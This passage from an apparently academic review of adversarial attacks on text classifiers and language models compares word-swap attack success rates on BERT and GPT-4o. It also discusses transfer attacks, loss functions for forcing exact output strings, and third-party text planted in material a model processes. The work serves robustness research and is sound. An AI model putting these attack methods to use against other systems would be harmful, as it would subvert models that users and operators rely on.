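| LimeAttack | 23.1% | 26.0 | 31.1% | 25.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, one attempt | 40.8% | 1 | 32.0% | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, five attempts | 63.7% | 5 | 56.1% | 5 |

Word swaps evidently still changed the answers of GPT-4o, a much larger model than BERT. HQA-Attack did far worse on GPT-4o than in its own tests on BERT, but it used about seven queries per text, while the BERT tests allowed up to 1,000. The gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is more robust. The paper's GPT-4.1 results for HQA-Attack and LeapAttack are harder to trust because every figure is the same for both tasks, which suggests a copying error.

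These success rates need a baseline from unaltered texts. A large language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and repeated attempts make it more likely that a label will change by chance. If GPT-4o changed its label 10% of the time with no edit, at least one of five attempts would appear to succeed about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each text before classifying it, the success rate of their one-attempt attack fell from 40.8% to 21.4% on emotional messages and from 32.0% to 26.5% on film reviews, so some of the effect of a word swap evidently depends on the exact word.

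The comparison does not include a distributional attack, although GBDA's transfer attack would work with only the target model's labels. An attacker could optimize Θ on an open model trained for the same task, then submit samples from the resulting distribution to GPT-4o. This would be the most direct way to extend the comparison to current models.

Some newer attacks use neither synonym lists nor a distribution over tokens. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has language models write the adversarial texts and tests them on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four classification tasks. It reports that the texts also fool models not used in the attack.

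### When the output is free text

A classifier's answer is either the correct label or another one, so GBDA's margin loss can measure the gap between them. When a model writes freely, there is no single label to flip, and the attacker has to choose another goal. If the goal is an exact string of tokens t₁, …, tₘ, the natural loss is

−Σₖ log p(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁),

where x is the input. This is much more demanding than changing a label. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 50%, it produces the whole string only about once in 1,000 attempts.

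In other tasks, an attack can partly succeed. Wang and colleagues treat translation as classification with infinitely many labels and measure how much an attack reduces the output's word overlap with a reference translation. Against Alibaba's English-to-Chinese system, the reduction reached 64%, with an average similarity of 0.86 between the original and altered inputs. But if an edit changes the meaning of the input, even a perfect translation of the new text will differ from the old reference, so a drop in overlap doesn't prove that the attack was valid.

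When no fixed reference exists, a person or another model has to judge the output. Rando and colleagues point out that model judges make mistakes and can be attacked too. A single reply may also not be enough to judge by, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that an evaluation has to compare whole distributions of possible responses.

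Similarity to an original may also stop mattering. Attacks on classifiers need it to ensure that the correct answer has not changed. As Rando and colleagues put it, replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier. But if a model should never produce a certain output, any input that produces it reveals a failure, however strange the input looks. GBDA's similarity penalty then has no purpose, and TextFooler has no original text to edit.

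Naturalness can still matter in practice. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a user who attacks a model directly, and doesn't need to hide the attack, from a third party who plants text in material that someone else's model will process. The third party may face stricter limits, for instance if a person or a filter checks the material first. Then a fluent attack could be more useful than a stronger one made of gibberish, and GBDA's fluency penalty might be worth the loss in attack strength. The contest and the GPT-2 tests did not measure fluency, so their results can't be used to judge this trade-off.
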